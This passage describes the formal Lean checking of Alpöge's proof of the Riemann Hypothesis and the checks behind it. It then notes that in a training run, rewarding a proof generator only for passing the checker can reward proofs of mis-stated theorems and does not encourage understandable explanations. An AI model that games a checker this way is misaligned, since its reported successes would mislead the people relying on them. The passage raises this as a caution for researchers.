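The following day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code. Sutherland's *Verification files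 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled and that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the full export in under 28 minutes.

A proof's length and difficulty are therefore no longer good reasons to think that it cannot be checked formally. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because it has a single, famous statement that experts had examined in advance. A training run needs thousands of statements, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a reward for proving the wrong theorem. Lean also does not measure whether people can understand a proof. The Lean community is still looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof, and rewarding a generator only for passing the checker does not encourage it to produce such explanations.
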